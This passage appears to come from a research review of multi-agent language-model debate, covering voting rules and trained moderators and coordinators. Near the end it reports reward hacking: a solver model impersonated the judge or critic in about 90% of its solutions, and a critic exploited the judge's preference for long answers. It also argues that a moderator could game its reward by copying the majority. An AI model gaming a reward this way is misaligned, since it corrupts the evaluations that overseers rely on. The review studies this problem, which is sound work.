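Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. The average for reasoning comes almost entirely from two tasks. Voting won by 26.4 points on the murder mysteries and 13.1 on the reading task, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA. The advantages of consensus on knowledge tasks are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often two to three points.

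Consensus also took fewer rounds, averaging 1.42 compared with 3.38 for voting, mostly because the debaters could not vote until they had finished three rounds. The long discussion probably hurt voting's accuracy. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the debaters talked for more rounds before voting.

The voting rule also affects how often debates reach a decision. Under approval voting, in which each debater can support as many answers as it likes, 59% of debates ended without a decision because the debaters often approved everything. Debates rarely ended this way under ordinary voting, in which each debater has one vote.

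Limiting discussion improved accuracy more than using a more sophisticated rule to choose the answer. When every debater had to draft its own answer before reading the others, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. When the debaters saw only each other's latest solutions, with no discussion, it rose by 7.4 points under the voting rules. Both changes keep the debaters' answers more independent, as the private questionnaires in Tanzania did for people.

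Kaesberg and colleagues also let agents challenge and replace the group's final answer, a power close to a judge's. The agents challenged 75% of answers that another model had deliberately made wrong. But when they challenged the group's real answers, their replacements were no better overall, and on the reasoning tasks they made the result worse in about 3% of cases. The agents were evidently better at recognising a planted error than at improving an answer the group had already discussed.

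None of the seven rules uses a judge, so these results don't show whether a judge would have done better. Other experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from a prompted judge. The judge in *Meta-Moderator* did about as well as a vote on GSM8K, and the judge in *Minority Sentinel* did slightly worse. A fair comparison would use the same transcripts for a vote and for a current model acting as judge, remove the debaters' names, and reverse their order in half of the runs.

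## Training a moderator on questions with known answers

A prompted moderator gets no feedback on whether its decisions were right. Hu and colleagues provided that feedback through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs and a numerical reward makes the better ones more likely. Their results show how many of the moderator's correct answers the debaters had already proposed.

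### What the moderator sees and does

Two debaters first answer the question independently. The moderator then reads the question and their latest responses, and does so again after each revision round. Each time, it writes either CONTINUE or STOP, and adds a final answer if it stops. After five rounds, a separate prompt forces it to answer.

The moderator sees an earlier argument only if a debater repeats it. It can stop the debate before the debaters have read each other's responses, and it decides without writing out any reasoning.

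For training examples, Hu and colleagues ran debates between copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions each from the training sets of GSM8K and MMLU. They saved every round as a separate example, with the right answer and a record of whether either debater had given it. The moderator doesn't see this extra information, which serves only to calculate the reward. The reward has three parts:

- **Format:** one point for a valid output, or half a point for STOP without an answer.
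- **Control:** a reward for stopping when a debater has the right answer, or for continuing when neither does. Hu and colleagues don't state its size, so the examples below assume one point.
- **Answer:** one point for stopping with the right answer.

Suppose the question is how many eggs are left from three boxes of twelve after five break. The right answer is 31. The table shows the total reward for two possible debate states as the sum of the format, control and answer rewards, in that order.

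| Moderator's output | Debaters answered 31 and 36 | Debaters answered 36 and 41 |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| STOP, 31 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| STOP, 36 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| STOP, no answer | 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares eight decisions the moderator makes for the same state. Each decision's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

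Suppose the debaters have answered 31 and 36, and the moderator stops with 31 three times, stops with 36 twice and continues three times. The rewards average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Stopping with 31 has an advantage of +1.15, stopping with 36 has an advantage of 0, and continuing has an advantage of −1.15. The update makes stopping with 31 more likely and continuing less likely. As the average reward rises, stopping with 36 will get a negative advantage too. Hu and colleagues made 3,000 such updates and left the debaters unchanged.

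### What the reward favours

When both debaters are wrong, the moderator receives a reward of 2 for continuing the debate. If it instead attempts its own solution, which is right with probability $p$, its average reward is $1 + p$, which is never more than 2. The reward therefore discourages the moderator from giving an answer that no debater has proposed.

In practice, the moderator doesn't know whether a debater is right. Let $c$ be the probability that at least one is, and $a$ the probability that the moderator would give the right answer if it stopped. Stopping earns $1 + c + a$ on average and continuing earns $1 + (1 - c)$, so stopping is better when

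$$2c + a > 1.$$

If a moderator picks the right answer whenever a debater has given it, and never otherwise, then $a = c$. It should then stop whenever $c$ is above one third, even though both debaters may well be wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on what another round would achieve, since continuing earns the control point whenever both debaters are wrong, even if they would never find the right answer.

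### Results with small debaters

The main experiment used two Llama-3.1-8B debaters and a moderator trained from the same model. The last column pools all 2,083 questions.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy reasoning step by step | 83.4% | 16.9% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Debate, majority vote | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 57.4% |
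| Debate, consensus | 81.8% | 22.9% | 27.2% | 69.8% | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Debate, prompted judge | 80.0% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 79.8% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 63.2% |

Only debate with the trained moderator did better overall than a single copy. It got 68 more questions right, and if the two sets of results were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The results on individual benchmarks are less conclusive. The lead was only two questions out of 500 on GSM8K and eleven on MATH500.

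Debate with the trained moderator also used 8 to 21 times as many tokens as the single copy. A vote among roughly ten independent answers would use a similar number of tokens and might do just as well, since voting without debate produced this model's whole gain in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues don't make this comparison. The majority vote in their main experiment has only two voters, so there is no majority when they disagree. Debate with the trained moderator did use 28% to 77% fewer tokens than debate with that vote, mostly because it stopped earlier.

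To check whether GRPO alone explains the gain, they also trained a single model on the same 1,000 questions. It reached 81.6% on GSM8K but only 4.6% on MATH500. The comparison is weak because they trained the version that answers directly, and the same model gets 33.6% on MATH500 without training when it reasons step by step.

The MATH500 scores look too low. A vote between two Qwen-2.5-7B debaters scored 14.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 69.6% for ordinary debate with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Strict answer matching is a likely cause, since the same formula can be written in several ways. If so, some of the trained moderator's gain may come from copying the debaters' notation exactly.

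### Where training didn't help

With Qwen-2.5-7B in every role, the trained moderator did clearly better than the prompted judge on MATH500 (29.4% compared with 19.0%) and somewhat better on StrategyQA (70.4% compared with 67.4%). On AMC, it scored 43.0% and the judge scored 43.4%, a gap of less than one problem. On MMLU, both scored 69.8%, while the untrained moderator scored 70.6%.

Hu and colleagues also had a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, moderate the 8B debaters. Training raised its accuracy on StrategyQA from 60.6% to 71.2% but lowered it on AMC from 26.5% to 22.9%, a difference of three problems.

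Gains were smaller with some of the stronger debaters. The trained Llama-3.1-8B moderator beat a vote between two Qwen-2.5-14B debaters by at most 1.2 points on any benchmark. With Qwen-3-30B debaters, it scored 59.6% on MATH500, compared with 30.4% for the vote, but did slightly worse than a single copy of Qwen-3-30B on GSM8K and StrategyQA.

The trained Llama moderator chooses when to stop a debate and which answer to give. An ablation that removed one of these powers at a time suggests that it needs both. With both, it got 63.2% of all questions right. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when it only chose the answer and every debate ran for three rounds, and to 57.9% when it only chose when to stop and a vote decided the answer.

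One possible explanation is that the debaters mostly agree by the third round, leaving the moderator little to choose between. Stopping earlier preserves their disagreements, but a vote between two debaters can't settle them. Stopping late can also lose a correct answer that both debaters had given. In one example, both chose the correct option, "friendship", and the untrained moderator let them continue. One debater then decided that no option really fitted and chose "luxury" by elimination, and the moderator adopted that answer. The trained moderator stopped the debate while both were still right.

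### Whose judgment won

The coverage and mis-aggregation counts for the two Llama debaters make it possible to trace where the correct answers came from.

| Benchmark | Untrained: a debater was right | Untrained: moderator missed it | Untrained: right answers no debater proposed | Trained: a debater was right | Trained: moderator missed it | Trained: right answers no debater proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
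| GSM8K | 432 | 33 | 0 | 431 | 12 | 0 |
| AMC | 21 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 180 | 25 | 14 | 187 | 8 | 0 |
| StrategyQA | 386 | 42 | 0 | 369 | 9 | 0 |
| MMLU | 385 | 77 | 0 | 351 | 15 | 0 |
| **All** | **1,404** | **185** | **17** | **1,362** | **45** | **0** |

On GSM8K, at least one debater had proposed the right answer to 431 of the 500 questions by the time the trained moderator stopped. The moderator got 12 of those wrong, which leaves 419 correct answers and matches its published accuracy of 83.8%. The same subtraction gives the published accuracy on all five benchmarks, so every correct final answer was one that a debater had proposed.

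The untrained moderator correctly answered 17 questions that neither debater had solved, but missed 185 right answers that a debater had proposed. After training, it no longer solved any questions that both debaters had got wrong, but it missed 140 fewer of the right answers they proposed. The debaters also proposed the right answer on 42 fewer questions, probably because the trained moderator stopped the debates earlier. The net gain was 81 correct answers. All three changes are in the direction the reward favours.

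The counts alone don't prove that the moderator weighed the debaters' arguments. It may have formed its own opinion and sided with whichever debater shared that opinion. Doing so in every disagreement would produce the same kind of result on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

The moderator's accuracy when it answers alone is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B gets 3.8% right on MATH500 when it answers directly, and training it to answer alone raised that to 4.6%. As a moderator that writes no reasoning, it got 35.8%. The 3B model gets 40.0% on MMLU when it reasons step by step, but 65.6% as the trained moderator of two 8B debaters, each of which would get about 62.6% alone. Training could have improved the 3B model's own answers, but probably not by 25 points. In these cases, most of the correct answers must have come from the debaters' work.

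The StrategyQA result is less clear. The 8B model scores 68.2% by answering directly, not far below its 72.0% as moderator, so its own answers could have settled many disagreements. Asking the trained moderator each question without the debaters' responses would help show whether they did.

Training can reduce a moderator's bias because the moderator loses reward whenever its preference makes it reject a debater's correct answer. Hiding names or adding judges has no such direct link to accuracy. But a bias can survive training if it doesn't reduce the moderator's reward on the training questions. For example, when the moderator can't tell which of two answers is right, always choosing the one listed last may earn as much reward as any other choice. Hu and colleagues don't test whether swapping the debaters' responses changes the trained moderator's decisions.

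### Coordinators with other powers

Hu and colleagues' moderator can only continue or stop the debate, but other researchers have trained models to steer the discussion. *Group Perspective Matters* trains two agents together. One chooses which messages each debater reads, and the other adjusts how random each debater's next response is. The reward for both depends on whether the final answer is correct.

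With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.3% on four mathematical benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote. The two agents also helped newer models, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on three mathematical benchmarks from 49.3% in ordinary debate to 62.6%. However, the published comparison for Claude doesn't include a single copy of the model or a vote without debate.

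Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to read eight independent solutions and write a final one, with no debate. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the model gets the same reward for writing its own correct solution as for choosing a correct one from the eight. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B got 35.7% alone, a vote got 45.9%, and the trained model got 50.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was right 61.4% of the time, so the trained model missed many correct answers that were among the eight.

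The choice of training questions affects how much such a model follows the majority. Zhao and colleagues got 46.1% when they trained only on cases where the majority was wrong, and 46.7% when they used all their data, where right majorities were far more common. They got their best result with one right-majority case for every two wrong-majority cases. A moderator trained on too few wrong majorities may learn to follow the vote.

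Coordinators can also divide up a task before any model proposes an answer. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on 960 problems with known answers. The trained model writes instructions for larger models, assigns each task to one of them, and selects which earlier results each can read. With GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models as workers, it averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, versus 74.8% for GPT-5 alone. A small coordinator can therefore improve on the results of workers that solve the problems much better than it does.

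In the basic version of this system, a worker writes the final answer, though the coordinator could still suggest one in its instructions. In *ODSA* (2026), only the workers write solutions, but the coordinator chooses which one to accept. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) delegates the decision to stop as well as the writing of solutions. It assigns a model to act as verifier, and the process ends when the verifier accepts the solution.

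Trained coordinators have since become commercial products. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Tang, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained to organise a team of other models. In its *Sakana Fugu* announcement, Sakana AI says the strongest version matches Anthropic's Fable 5 on engineering, scientific and reasoning benchmarks. A score for the whole team doesn't show how much the coordinator contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies a gap in research on how to credit the coordinator's decisions separately.

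### What a reward teaches without an answer key

One option is to train a moderator on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. Hu and colleagues trained only on GSM8K and MMLU questions, and the Llama moderator also improved on the other three benchmarks. But those benchmarks have answer keys too, so we can't tell from these results whether the skill would carry over to policy questions or forecasts.

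Another option is to treat the majority answer as the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses when this misleads. In a vote between two answers, more votes make the majority label less accurate if the model is usually wrong. If it is right 40% of the time, a majority of 15 independent answers is right only 21% of the time.

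*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO can also penalise dissent heavily. If seven of eight outputs give the majority answer and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 otherwise, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the dissenting output gets −2.65, even if only the dissenting output is correct.

Majority labels can still work well. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) measured training updates in five models and found that majority labels changed the models in almost the same direction as correct labels did. Wrong labels largely cancel out if their errors have no common pattern. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. Even so, training on correct labels gave better final results.

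A moderator is a difficult case for this approach because it can read the debaters' answers. If the label is the debaters' majority answer, the label's errors follow a rule that the moderator can easily learn. Under Hu and colleagues' reward, the moderator could get the maximum score by stopping the debate immediately and repeating the majority answer, which would give the same result as a majority vote while using more compute. Taking labels from a separate group of models would make this harder, but wouldn't correct errors that both groups share.

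A judge model could provide the reward instead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on math problems, using the answer key only to measure the results. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward from the judge kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

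Adding a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and helped maintain it. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because, in early tests without one, it exploited the judge's preference for long responses and won almost every time. A moderator trained this way could likewise learn to satisfy the judge, and the judge's errors would then influence the debate's outcome.

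Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic model with known answers in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the unchanged judge of the right verdict. When the correct answers are known, training the agent that decides may therefore work better than training another agent to persuade it.

When the goal is a good discussion, the reward can come from preferences about how to moderate. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed a language-model moderator for groups of three people. They left the model's weights unchanged and had a language model write and revise a list of rules for it. At each stage, a judge model calibrated against human ratings compared what the moderator would do under the new and previous rules.

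The final 53 rules mostly refine when the moderator should speak. Under them, it should stay silent while people are talking productively, and ask questions instead of suggesting numbers that might anchor the group. In comparisons on recorded conversations, the judge preferred the learned rules to expert-written prompts 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

In 462 live conversations, participants reported less friction than those in an earlier study that used the expert prompts (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the moderator spoke about 25% less often. Groups choosing a charity agreed unanimously 83.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% in the earlier study, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to the two studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the results.

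None of these measures tests whether a group reached a correct answer. The moderator learned from the reward to interrupt less and ask better questions, but it could not learn which participant was right. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use such a moderator to steer a group. Because the moderator cites a written rule for each decision, an auditor can at least look for rules that favour one side.
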